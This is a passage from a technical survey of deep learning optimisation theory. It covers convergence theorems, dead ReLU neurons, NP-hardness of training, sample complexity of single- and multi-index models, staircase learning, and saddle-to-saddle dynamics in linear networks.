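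The proof again uses the fact that an analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Tanh, softmax, layer normalisation and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) are analytic, so networks built from them are too. ReLU is not analytic because it has a kink at zero. For given weights, the determinant of JJᵀ is an analytic function of the training inputs, so if it is nonzero for one set of inputs, it is nonzero for almost all others.

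Wang needs a wide layer to find one such set of inputs, because the nd rows of J can be independent only if there are at least nd weights. In multi-layer transformers, only the last feedforward block has to be wide, and more than nd hidden neurons are enough. In Wang's setup d is also the number of input coordinates, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, would require about 154 million neurons in that block. Mu and Klabjan call the condition highly unrealistic, and Wang notes that it may not be sharp.

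A training step could still move ordinary weights into the bad set where μ is zero. As in Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's argument, this happens only from a negligible set of starting weights, unless the step size is one of finitely many exceptional values. The layers may also need a tiny rescaling. Residual connections help for a related reason. Adding αx to a layer's output adds α to every eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian, so only finitely many values of α can make the Jacobian singular at a given point.

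The theorem covers training until the gradient is smaller than a threshold ε. Until then, the weights stay in a ball around some stationary point, and the loss is smooth inside that ball. With a standard random initialisation, and ε not too small, the bound on the ball's radius has the same order as the length of the initial weight vector, so training need not be lazy. The permitted step size depends on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, but not on the largest width.

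After k steps, the loss is at most its initial value times the product of 1 − cημₛ/n over all steps s, where c is a positive constant. This bound tends to zero only if the μₛ add up to infinity. If they shrink too quickly, it levels off above zero even though every μₛ is positive.

### Where training can still end

Wang's second theorem has a short proof. At a stationary point, Jᵀr = 0. If that point is outside the bad set, JJᵀ is invertible, so r = 0 and the network fits every example. But training may stay outside the bad set at every step and still converge to a point inside it.

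A model with one weight a shows how serious this can be. Suppose its output is a³ − 3a and the only training example has label 3. The bad set consists of a = −1 and a = 1, where the derivative of the output is zero. The only other stationary point is a ≈ 2.10, where the loss is zero. Gradient flow from every start below 1 converges to a = −1, where the output is 2 and the loss is ½, so a half-line of starting points leads to the bad set even though that set has measure zero.

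This model is too small to meet Wang's width condition, and it does not prove that wide networks have such points, but it shows why a theorem about almost all weights need not cover the weights at which training ends. Wang acknowledges that the result is about the landscape and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a global minimum. Stopping when the gradient is small does not avoid the problem, because the inequality then bounds the loss only by nε²/(2μ), which can be large near the bad set.

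### Convergence rates without a width condition

Mu and Klabjan's theorem holds for any width and any starting point, and it gives a convergence rate. For a network with p layers, they bound the change in the gradient between two points by the distance between them times a factor that depends on the loss and on a polynomial of degree 2p − 2 in the lengths of the two weight vectors. If the weights grow, the step size therefore has to shrink roughly like 1/‖θ‖^(2p−2). The two-weight network, where p = 2, fits this pattern because its sharpness at a minimum, a² + b², has degree 2.

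The rate follows from a lower bound on S, the sum of all step sizes so far. As under ordinary smoothness, each step lowers the loss by at least a constant times η‖∇L‖². The total decrease is bounded, so the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most a constant divided by S, and the weights have moved a distance of at most order √S. The current step size is therefore at least of order 1/S^(p−1), which makes S at least of order T^(1/p) after T steps. The smallest squared gradient norm is then at most of order 1/T^(1/p).

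Cutting this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps with two layers and 10 billion times as many with ten. If the weights stay bounded, the rate is 1/T at every depth. Mu and Klabjan leave open whether depth slows training this much. They tested the effect of depth on CIFAR-10, using networks whose layers share their weights so that adding layers adds no parameters. Deeper networks generally trained more slowly, but the two-layer network's loss fell quickly and then levelled off above all the others. In a run ten times as long, its weights kept growing after the loss had stopped falling. Mu and Klabjan take this as a sign of a stationary point at infinity, which the weights can approach only by growing without limit.

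Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, assume that the weights stay bounded, which rules out such runs. But they cover the methods practitioners use, above all Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. They prove that every bounded run of Adam on a fully connected network with analytic activations converges to a single critical point. The same holds for plain gradient descent, momentum and nine other methods. The gradients must come from the full training set, and the step size must shrink like 1/t^ν, with ν above ¾ and at most 1. The gap between the loss and its limit then shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(1−ν), or 1/log t if ν = 1.

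Their proof uses a Łojasiewicz-type inequality, like Li and colleagues' proof for two ReLU neurons. This inequality compares the size of the gradient with the gap between the current loss and the loss at a nearby critical point. The loss at that point may be high, so the inequality can be used to prove that training converges, but not that it converges to a low loss.

### Neurons that never receive a gradient

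Do and colleagues study ReLU networks with biases, in which a neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(w·x + b). If w·x + b starts out negative for every possible input, the neuron outputs zero and the gradient for its weights is zero, so the optimiser never changes it and it stays inactive.

Each neuron in the first layer starts inactive with some fixed positive probability, independently of the others. The probability of having fewer than three inactive neurons therefore falls exponentially with the layer's width. Three inactive neurons are enough to prevent gradient descent from reaching the global minimum, as long as the best achievable loss is positive and no two training inputs are the same.

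The reason is simplest in a network with one hidden layer. Three ReLU neurons can form a tent along any direction in which the training inputs all have different components. This tent is a function that is zero at every training input except one, so adding it can remove the error on that example without changing the others. A network with three inactive neurons therefore does worse than some network of the same size that uses them. In deeper networks, the correction also has to pass through the later layers, which makes the proof much longer.

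With n examples, removing the largest error lowers the average loss by at least a fraction 1/n. For 50,000 examples, this argument guarantees a gap of only 0.002% of the loss. The real gap may be larger, since a wide network has many inactive neurons and effectively trains like a narrower one.

How wide a network must be to start with several inactive neurons depends heavily on the number of inputs. If all weights and biases are standard Gaussian and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, a quarter of the neurons start out inactive with one input. With ten inputs, the share is about six in a million, so a layer needs nearly half a million neurons to have three inactive ones on average. A neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every training example, but not on every possible input, also receives no gradient. Such neurons are more common, but the theorem does not count them.

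Depth causes a different and much worse failure. A later layer receives only non-negative inputs. If all its weights and biases are negative, it outputs zero, the whole network computes a constant, and gradient descent never changes the layer. With at most w neurons per layer and symmetric random weights, a given layer starts this way with probability at least 2^(−w(w+1)). For w = 3 this bound is 1 in 4,096, so it takes about 2,800 layers to guarantee an even chance of failure. For w = 10 it takes about 10³³.

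Both arguments assume only that the optimiser does not change a weight whose gradient has always been zero. They therefore apply to stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam, with any step sizes. The theorem does not cover AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. But shrinking all of an inactive neuron's weights by the same factor does not activate it, so the problem probably remains.

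Do and colleagues stress that their theorem does not imply that training fails. If training succeeds in the cases they cover, they write, it must do so by reaching a loss close to the optimum without attaining it. Safran and Shamir's student networks, which get stuck close to the optimum, are an example.

### The premise that separates the theorems

Du and colleagues also studied ReLU networks and proved that gradient descent brings their training loss to zero. These networks can have inactive neurons too.

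| | Du and colleagues | Wang | Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | analytic | ReLU |
| Size of the network | very wide relative to the data | one layer with more than nd neurons | too small to fit the data exactly |
| Conclusion | zero training loss | a small gradient | the loss stays above the best achievable |

The two settings differ in the lowest loss the network can achieve. A ReLU network with about as many neurons as examples can fit any training set in which all inputs differ. If the data stay fixed while the network grows, the lowest achievable loss therefore becomes zero, and Do and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. Their limit requires the training set to grow with the network, fast enough that the network can't fit it exactly. In Du and colleagues' setting, some neurons may be useless, but the rest are enough to fit the data.

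Wang's theorem and Do and colleagues' also differ in the activation function. Under Wang's width condition, the set where μ vanishes has zero volume. For ReLU, the set of weights that leave a neuron inactive has positive volume, so a random initialization can land in it. The difference is smaller in practice, because a GELU neuron with an input of −6 has a slope of about −3.5 × 10⁻⁸. The neuron is not strictly stuck, but gradient descent hardly moves it.

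### Worst-case hardness

NP-hardness results apply to every training method, not only to gradient descent. In the classic example, Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with three neurons is NP-complete. The network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any weights fit a given training set. It remains NP-complete even if the output neuron only checks whether both hidden neurons output 1.

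The proof turns a colouring puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to colour each element of a set red or blue so that no subset in a given list has only one colour. Each element becomes an input coordinate. The all-zero input gets label 1, each input with a single 1 gets label 0, and each subset becomes an input with 1s at its elements' coordinates and label 1.

In any fit, at least one hidden neuron outputs 0 on each single-element input, and that neuron determines the element's colour. No neuron can do this for every element of one of the puzzle's subsets. Since the neuron outputs 1 on the all-zero input, its threshold is negative, and its weight on each of these elements would be at or below that threshold. The sum of the weights would then also be at or below it, so the neuron would output 0 on the whole subset, which contradicts the label. Weights that fit the data therefore solve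 the puzzle, and any solution gives weights that fit the data.

The difficulty is in finding an exact fit with a network that is barely large enough. A network with one hidden neuron per example can fit the encoded puzzle easily, but only a fit with two hidden neurons yields a colouring.

*Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves a hardness result for a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax. The prompt contains several sequences of zeros and ones from the same Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before, and the transformer has to predict the last state of a further sequence. Its output is linear in certain sums of products of its weights, and the loss is strictly convex in these sums, so their best values have an explicit formula. However, finding weights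 that produce these values is NP-hard in the length of the sequences.

For sequences of length 2, there are four weights and three sums, and Ding and colleagues give the optimal weights explicitly. For length 6, 36 weights would have to produce 105 prescribed values, which is usually impossible. In that case, the transformer's best weights cannot produce all of those values, and the theorem does not show that these weights are hard to find. The proof also encodes a geometric separation problem by fixing some of the weights. The best values for Markov chains depend only on the sequence length, the number of examples and the probability of the first state, so it is less clear that these values are hard to match. As with the colouring puzzle, a larger model does better. In experiments with three states instead of two, accuracy rose from 55% with one layer to 98% with three layers.

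A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its inputs are hard, and the hard training sets in Blum and Rivest's proof encode puzzles. Nothing suggests that photographs, text, or labels from a randomly chosen teacher have that structure. Proving that typical data are hard to learn requires other tools, such as lower bounds for algorithms that access the data only through gradient queries.

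## Finding one hidden direction in the data

When the labels depend on only one direction in the input, researchers can calculate how many examples gradient descent needs to find that direction. The number depends on the shape of the target function and on whether training reuses examples. Comparing this number with how many examples a fixed kernel needs gives the clearest proof that feature learning helps.

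### One direction and its Hermite expansion

In a single-index model, the label is y = g(v·x) plus noise, where the input x is Gaussian with d independent coordinates, v is an unknown unit vector, and g is the link function. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies the simplest student network, a single neuron g(w·x) that is given the correct g and learns only the unit vector w. The overlap q = w·v measures its progress, and is 0 when w is perpendicular to v and 1 when w equals v.

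Hermite polynomials make the loss easy to compute. The first three are

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = z² − 1, h₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

For a standard Gaussian z, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Any link function with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. Let cₖ be the weight of hₖ after rescaling it to variance 1. The average of hⱼ(w·x)hₖ(v·x), rescaled in the same way, is qᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. Up to a constant from the noise, the population loss is therefore

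L(q) = c₁²(1 − q) + c₂²(1 − q²) + c₃²(1 − q³) + …

Every term of this loss falls as q rises from 0 to 1, so gradient flow finds v from any start with positive overlap. Its speed depends on the information exponent, the lowest degree k ≥ 1 with cₖ ≠ 0. The exponent is 1 for ReLU and for z³, 2 for z², and 3 for h₃. Since z³ = h₃ + 3h₁, subtracting 3z from z³ removes its linear part and raises the exponent from 1 to 3.

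### Why a random start is slow

A random w has an overlap q with v of about 1/√d in absolute value. The overlap is negative half the time, which makes no difference for even link functions. For odd exponents, the theorems assume that q starts positive. Near q = 0, the slope of the loss is proportional to qᵏ⁻¹. For h₃ and d = 1,000, the slope is about 0.003 at the start and 0.75 at q = ½.

Online SGD takes one step per example and never uses an example twice. Suppose it takes T steps of size η. Two conditions determine how large T must be, up to constants:

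- The signal must have time to grow. Each step raises q by about ηqᵏ⁻¹, so for k ≥ 3 the escape from q = 1/√d takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps.
- The noise must not drown the signal. Each gradient has a random error of order 1 along v, and over T steps these errors add up to about η√T. This has to stay below 1/√d, so η can be at most 1/√(dT).

Putting the second condition into the first gives T ≥ d^(k−1). The theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues confirm this up to logarithms:

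| Information exponent | Example | Online SGD fails with far fewer examples than | It succeeds with far more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | d | d |
| 2 | z² | d log d | d(log d)² |
| k ≥ 3 | h₃ (k = 3) | d^(k−1) | d^(k−1)(log d)² |

For k ≥ 3, the lower bound assumes steps small enough to control the noise. With larger steps, the argument still rules out success with far fewer than d^(k/2) examples.

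With 1,000 inputs, h₃ therefore takes about a million examples. Almost all of them are needed to reach a noticeable overlap, because the rest of the descent takes only about d examples whatever the exponent. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for h₃ from a random start. Runs that started from an overlap of ½ used 1.5 million examples and converged rapidly.

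### What a fixed kernel needs

A lazy network needs far more than a million examples to learn this target, which has 1,000 unknown numbers. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied kernel methods whose kernel K(x, x′) does not change when both inputs are rotated together. The tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks have this property at any depth. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they proved that with fewer than d^(ℓ+1−δ) examples, for any fixed δ > 0, such a method does no better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. The best quadratic approximation to h₃(v·x) is essentially zero, so a kernel method learns nothing useful about this target until it has about d³ examples, or a billion for d = 1,000.

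A dimension count shows why. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input. These functions span at most n dimensions and do not depend on the labels. The polynomials of pure degree 3 in 1,000 variables fill about 167 million dimensions, and the direction of h₃(v·x) in that space depends on v. Averaged over v, an n-dimensional space captures at most a fraction n/167,000,000 of the target's variance. Rotation invariance makes all v equally hard, so the same limit applies to each v. With a million examples, a kernel method can therefore explain at most about 0.6% of the variance. A neuron that turns towards v avoids this limit because its feature depends on the labels.

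The comparison slightly favors the neuron of Ben Arous and colleagues, because it is given the link function and the kernel is not. But networks that have to learn the link function can also need fewer examples than kernels. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a three-layer network needs about d examples to learn a single-index target, while a kernel needs dᵖ, where p is the degree of the link. The first stage of training finds v from the linear part of the target, so the result applies to exponent 1 but not to h₃. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) proves a similar gap, d² examples against dᵖ, for a large family of degree-p polynomials whose quadratic part reveals the hidden directions.

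The kernel bound also applies only to predictions. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary kernel predictor and averaged the outer products of its gradients with themselves. The leading eigenvectors of this average recover the hidden directions once the kernel has learned a low-degree part of the target that involves them all. For z³, slightly more than d examples are enough to find v this way, although accurate prediction takes d³. The method gives no advantage for h₃, which has no lower-degree part. A kernel fit can therefore reveal the right direction even when its predictions are inaccurate, and a second fit restricted to that direction could then learn the rest.

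### Changing the labels first

Another algorithm can estimate v from far fewer examples than the million that online SGD needs for h₃. It first changes each label y = h₃(v·x) to 1 if y > 2, to −1 if y < −2, and to 0 otherwise. Since z³ − 3z exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, the new label is the sign of v·x whenever |v·x| > 2. The new label has a linear part, so its information exponent is 1, and the average of (new label) × x over the examples estimates v. For d = 1,000, the estimate's overlap with v is about 0.7 after 4,000 examples and 0.95 after 40,000. With the original labels, the same average converges to zero.

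*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general measure of difficulty, the generative exponent k*. It is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. The generative exponent is 1 for h₃ and 2 for z². It is 2 for z² because the label contains no information about the sign of v·x, so no transformation can create a linear part.

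Damian and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms need at least about d^(k*/2) examples. These algorithms have no access to individual examples, only to averages of functions of x and y, each with an error of roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The same lower bound holds for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. With unlimited computing time, about d examples are enough for any of these targets, so both kinds of algorithm need more examples than necessary when k* is above 2. Damian and colleagues also constructed smooth link functions with arbitrarily large k*, but such functions are unusual, and common ones have k* of at most 2. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong label noise can create large gaps even when k* is at most 2.

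Correlational algorithms are a narrower class that can query only averages of y times a function of x. According to *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025), the best algorithm in this class needs about d^(k/2) examples, where k is the information exponent, and achieves this by smoothing the loss. Online SGD on the squared loss appears to belong to this class, because the gradient on a fresh example, (f(x) − y)∇f(x), is linear in y.

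For h₃ the counts are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 1 billion |
| Online SGD | d² | 1 million |
| Best correlational algorithm | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Best methods, such as relabelling | d | 1,000 |

### Using examples twice

Practitioners usually go through their training data more than once, and this turns out to be enough to escape the correlational bound. Consider a neuron with output weight a, trained on the correlation loss. On an example (x, y), one step of size η changes its weights to

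w + ηayσ′(w·x)x.

If the next step uses the same example, its gradient is proportional to

yσ′(w·x + ηay‖x‖²σ′(w·x))x.

In the second step, the label also appears inside σ′, so the gradient is a nonlinear function of y. Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d is enough to make this effect substantial. The second step in effect trains on transformed labels, and the generative exponent replaces the information exponent.

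Bruna and Hsu credit this idea to three groups working in 2024. Two of them proved that networks learn single-index targets with k* of at most 2 from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. One proof allows only polynomial transformations of the labels, and the other covers only polynomial link functions. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extended the result to generic targets with one or a few hidden directions. In its proof, the first stage of training repeatedly multiplies every hidden weight vector by nearly the same matrix. This is the power method for finding leading eigenvectors, and it turns the neurons towards the hidden directions. The second stage fits the output weights.

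Nearly all these proofs assume the layers are trained separately or at very different speeds, which is not how practitioners train them. They also leave out constant factors, and the logarithms can be large at realistic sizes.

The correlational lower bound was correct, but it did not cover gradient descent on repeated examples. The general statistical-query bound might be avoidable in the same way, because its connection to gradient descent is also only heuristic. Some problems that are hard for statistical-query algorithms are easy for other algorithms. For example, Gaussian elimination quickly solves parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among some unknown input bits is odd.

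### Six examples per dimension

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) let the number of examples n and the dimension d grow with the ratio n/d fixed, in order to find the constant in front of d. They trained the hidden weights by gradient descent on the full training set, starting from random weights of length 1.

The main example is phase retrieval, where y = (v·x)². When n/d exceeds 0.5, the best known algorithm achieves an overlap with v that does not vanish as d grows. No algorithm can do this below 0.5. A single neuron with GELU activation needs a ratio n/d of about 6. For d = 1,000, that means about 6,000 examples instead of 500.

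Training has two phases. In any fixed number of steps, the neuron learns nothing about v: its overlap tends to zero as d grows. The weights still change, and the training loss falls because the neuron is overfitting. What happens next depends on the Hessian of the training loss, which for one neuron has the form

H = (1/n)(g₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + gₙxₙxₙᵀ).

gᵢ depends on the label yᵢ and the neuron's current output. Labels are large where v·x is large in absolute value. The neuron's output is too low on these examples, which tends to make gᵢ negative and makes the loss curve downwards along v. With few examples, random variation spreads the eigenvalues of H over a wide band that hides this effect. Above a critical ratio n/d, one negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector has a clear overlap with v.

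The proof is difficult because the weights depend on the same examples that enter the Hessian. To handle this, Montanari and Wang condition on the path training has taken so far. Given that path, the matrix of inputs is a fresh Gaussian matrix plus a correction whose rank does not grow with d. The correction can move only a few eigenvalues out of the band, and a small system of equations determines where they go.

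The critical ratio rises during training. For the GELU neuron it is about 4.35 at the start, 5.85 after ten steps, and 6.05 in the limit of many steps. For a bounded activation that is quadratic near zero, it rises from 2.0 to 3.6. The early steps, which only overfit, therefore make the Hessian less informative.

This also explains the distance from 0.5. The best algorithm computes the leading eigenvector of a matrix like H, but chooses the weights gᵢ to make v stand out as much as possible, whereas gradient descent uses whatever weights the activation, the loss and the early steps produce. When Montanari and Wang started the GELU neuron from the best algorithm's estimate instead of a random vector, it needed about a fifth as many examples.

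The theory predicts delayed generalisation, or grokking, just above the critical ratio. The neuron first overfits, and only later follows the negative eigenvector to v. The closer n/d is to the critical ratio, the less the eigenvalue stands out and the longer the delay. The GELU runs with 5,000 inputs behaved this way:

| n/d | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | the overlap stayed near zero |
| 10 | test loss dropped after about 300 steps |
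| 15 | test loss dropped after about 100 steps |
| 50 | fast learning with hardly any gap between training and test loss |

Whether the same mechanism causes grokking on modular arithmetic, where researchers first reported it, is a separate question.

One part of the argument is still heuristic. The theorems describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps as d grows, and extending them to the limit of many steps requires assuming that the simplified equations for training converge. But gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like log d to leave the region around the starting overlap, and nobody has proved that it follows the negative eigenvector for that long. Simulations with 60 runs at each setting and up to 4,000 inputs support the heuristic. The share of runs that found v jumped from near zero to near one close to the predicted ratios for both activations.

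The theorems cover networks with one neuron or very many, but not the widths in between. In simulations, five GELU neurons needed a ratio of about 3.5. It is unclear whether the ratio keeps falling as networks get wider. It rose slightly when the width grew in proportion to d.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The Hermite calculation depends on the inputs being Gaussian, so the counts could be too high or too low for images or text. For instance, the inputs may vary more along the useful direction than along most others. Montanari and Wang list how structure in the inputs interacts with structure in the target as an open problem.

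Bruna and Hsu cite a proof that the analysis based on the information exponent holds for any input distribution that looks the same in all directions. For exponents 1 and 2, it also holds for inputs that deviate slightly from Gaussian, by order 1/√d. Gheissari and Jagannath studied inputs with independent coordinates that may have any distribution. In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, Bruna (2026) relates their work to his assumption that the hidden direction is spread over many coordinates. His inputs are still Gaussian, but his target has a structure closer to that of images, with K layers that each apply one single-index feature to patches of the previous layer's output. Online SGD that trains all the layers together learns this target from about d^(K−1) examples, although each input has dᴷ numbers. The proof requires a link function with information exponent 1 and a favourable start,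 whose probability does not shrink as d grows.

The advantage over fixed features holds without the Gaussian assumption. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves it for a family of targets under every input distribution. The inputs consist of m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has a hidden rule that requires certain bits to have certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. Linear predictors on a fixed set of features can represent all these targets only if the number of features is exponential in m. A two-layer ReLU network learns them in time exponential in only m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

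The network takes one step on its hidden weights, using only the sign of each gradient entry and adding random noise to the biases. The noise leaves some neurons active on just a few positive examples. After this step, these neurons count the bits that never occur in those examples, and ordinary SGD then trains the output weights. The algorithm differs considerably from normal practice, though Barzilai describes it as natural. Each neuron is connected to only one block, so the network's designer must know in advance which bits belong together. The training time also grows faster than any polynomial in m.

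## Finding several directions, and in what order

When a target depends on several hidden directions, finding one can let gradient descent find the next. The difficulty of learning the target therefore depends on how its parts build on each other.

In a multi-index model, the average label for an input x is g(Lx), where L is an r × d matrix and r is usually much smaller than d. Bruna and Hsu explain that when r is as small as possible, the data determine the space spanned by the rows of L, but not the rows themselves. For example, (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is the same function for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂ in a given plane.

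### Staircases and leaps

Suppose the input consists of d bits, each 1 or −1, and the label depends on three of them. Compare the targets

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

While a network's output is still negligible, the gradient moves the weight wᵢ of a neuron σ(w·x) in proportion to the average of yσ′(w·x)xᵢ. Expanding σ′ in powers of w·x gives the leading terms, up to constants:

| Target | Signal for w₁ | Signal for w₂ | Signal for w₃ |
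|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | w₁ | w₁w₂ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | w₂w₃ | w₁w₃ | w₁w₂ |

With the first target, w₁ grows immediately, which creates a signal for w₂, and the two together create one for w₃. With the second target, every signal is a product of two weights. The weights start at about 1/√d, so the signals start at about 1/d, and no progress is visible until all three weights have grown together.

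Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved a theorem about this contrast for two-layer networks with mean-field scaling. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. They proved that SGD that uses each example once can learn a fixed target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has this property. As d grows, the initial weights on the few relevant bits tend to zero, so training approaches a limit in which they start at exactly zero. For x₁x₂x₃, all three signals are then zero, so these weights stay at zero. Linear methods with fixed features need at least about d³ examples for both targets.

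The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ is an exception. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves it unchanged, so in the limit every neuron keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄. Swapping only x₃ and x₄ then changes the target but not the network's output, so the network can't fit the target. Changing one coefficient breaks the symmetry.

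*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended the idea to larger jumps. When the terms of the target are listed in some order, each term adds a number of new variables, possibly zero. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest number as small as possible. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and a new variable counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because the last term adds four variables. h₂(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + h₂(x₃) + h₃(x₁)h₈(x₃) has leap 2, because each of the first three terms adds one variable with degree 2 and the last term adds none. For a single-index model, the leap equals the information exponent.

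They conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(L−1) examples for a target of leap L, or about d if L is 1, again with rare exceptions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives the following for three targets on six variables:

| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Online SGD | Online SGD with d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² | 10,000 |
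| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d | 100 |

Adding one term of degree 3 to the first target makes it a million times cheaper to learn.

### What the proofs change in the algorithm

Abbe and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and nested targets, in which each term contains the previous one and adds new variables of total degree at least 2. The hidden weights find all the relevant variables in about d^(L−1) steps. If the terms are plain products of variables, as in the second row of the table, the network then also fits the target. The proof needs several changes to SGD:

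- The hidden weights train first and the output weights afterwards, while the biases stay frozen.
- The output weights start extremely small, so the network's output stays negligible while the hidden weights train.
- A projection after each step caps the large hidden weights and rescales the small ones. Without it, the hidden weights could keep growing, because the error does not shrink until the output weights train.
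- The hidden directions must be coordinate axes, because the projection treats each coordinate separately.

Ordinary SGD seems to work without these changes. In one run with 100 input bits and 300 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 variables. The test error fell in steps separated by plateaus.

The proof explains the total training time better than it explains the length of each plateau. It uses a step size small enough for the largest leap, which makes the smaller leaps slower than they need to be. With an adjusted step size, a leap of size l takes about d^(l−1) steps, but only if the leaps grow as training proceeds. No one has proved what happens when a large leap comes before a small one.

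Abbe and colleagues also proved that correlational algorithms need at least order d^L queries for bits and d^(L/2) for Gaussian inputs. For Gaussian inputs, reusing or relabelling examples can avoid this bound, as with h₃ in the previous section. Relabelling doesn't help with x₁x₂x₃ on bits, because the label takes only two values, so every function of the label is linear in it.

### The solved case: a linear network

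*SGD learning on neural networks* describes training that moves from one saddle to the next, with a plateau at each. The simplest model of these saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a linear network with one hidden layer. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this model for special starting weights.

The network computes BAx, and the inputs have identity covariance. The matrix of correlations between inputs and labels has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and each of these belongs to a mode, a pair of one input direction and one output direction. In the special start, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then do not interact, and each follows gradient flow on the two-weight loss ½(ab − s)². If a = b at the start, the product u = ab obeys

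du/dt = 2u(s − u).

From a small value u₀, the product grows like e^(2st), and it reaches s/2 after a time of about

(1/2s) log(s/u₀).

Strong modes therefore come first. For three modes that all start at u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the total loss begins at 10.5 and falls as follows:

| Strength s | Time until half learned | Time from 10% to 90% | Loss once the mode is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
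| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0 |

Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself, so the steps are sharper. On each plateau, the network is close to one of the strict saddles from the section on local minima, where BA keeps only some of the singular directions.

The modes compete when the weights start at random values, and the exact solution no longer applies. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that it was still a good approximation when the random weights were small. They also found that a network with tanh activations learned the same task in much the same way, but they warn that this probably depends on the task. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) makes the saddle-to-saddle picture precise in the limit as the initial weights go to zero. In this limit, the weights at suitably rescaled times converge to a strict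 saddle that contains only some of the modes.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, propose a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss for two-layer networks that start small. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. Let r(x) be the label minus the output of the active neurons. The utility of a dormant neuron with weights θ is

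U(θ) = average of r(x) × (output of the neuron on x).

The procedure repeats two steps.

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards higher utility and lengthens at a rate proportional to its utility. Dormant neurons add almost nothing to the output, so they do not affect each other. The step ends when one of them reaches a length of about 1 and becomes active.
2. The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss until they settle at a minimum. This changes r and with it the utility of the remaining dormant neurons.

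If doubling a neuron's weights quadruples its output, the logarithm of its length grows at the rate 2U. A neuron that starts at length α and quickly turns to its best direction therefore takes a time of about log(1/α)/(2U) to reach a length of order 1. In the linear network the best utility is s/2, so this time is log(1/α)/s, which agrees with Saxe and colleagues' formula because u₀ is about α². If the output grows with the cube of the weights, the time is much longer, of order 1/α.

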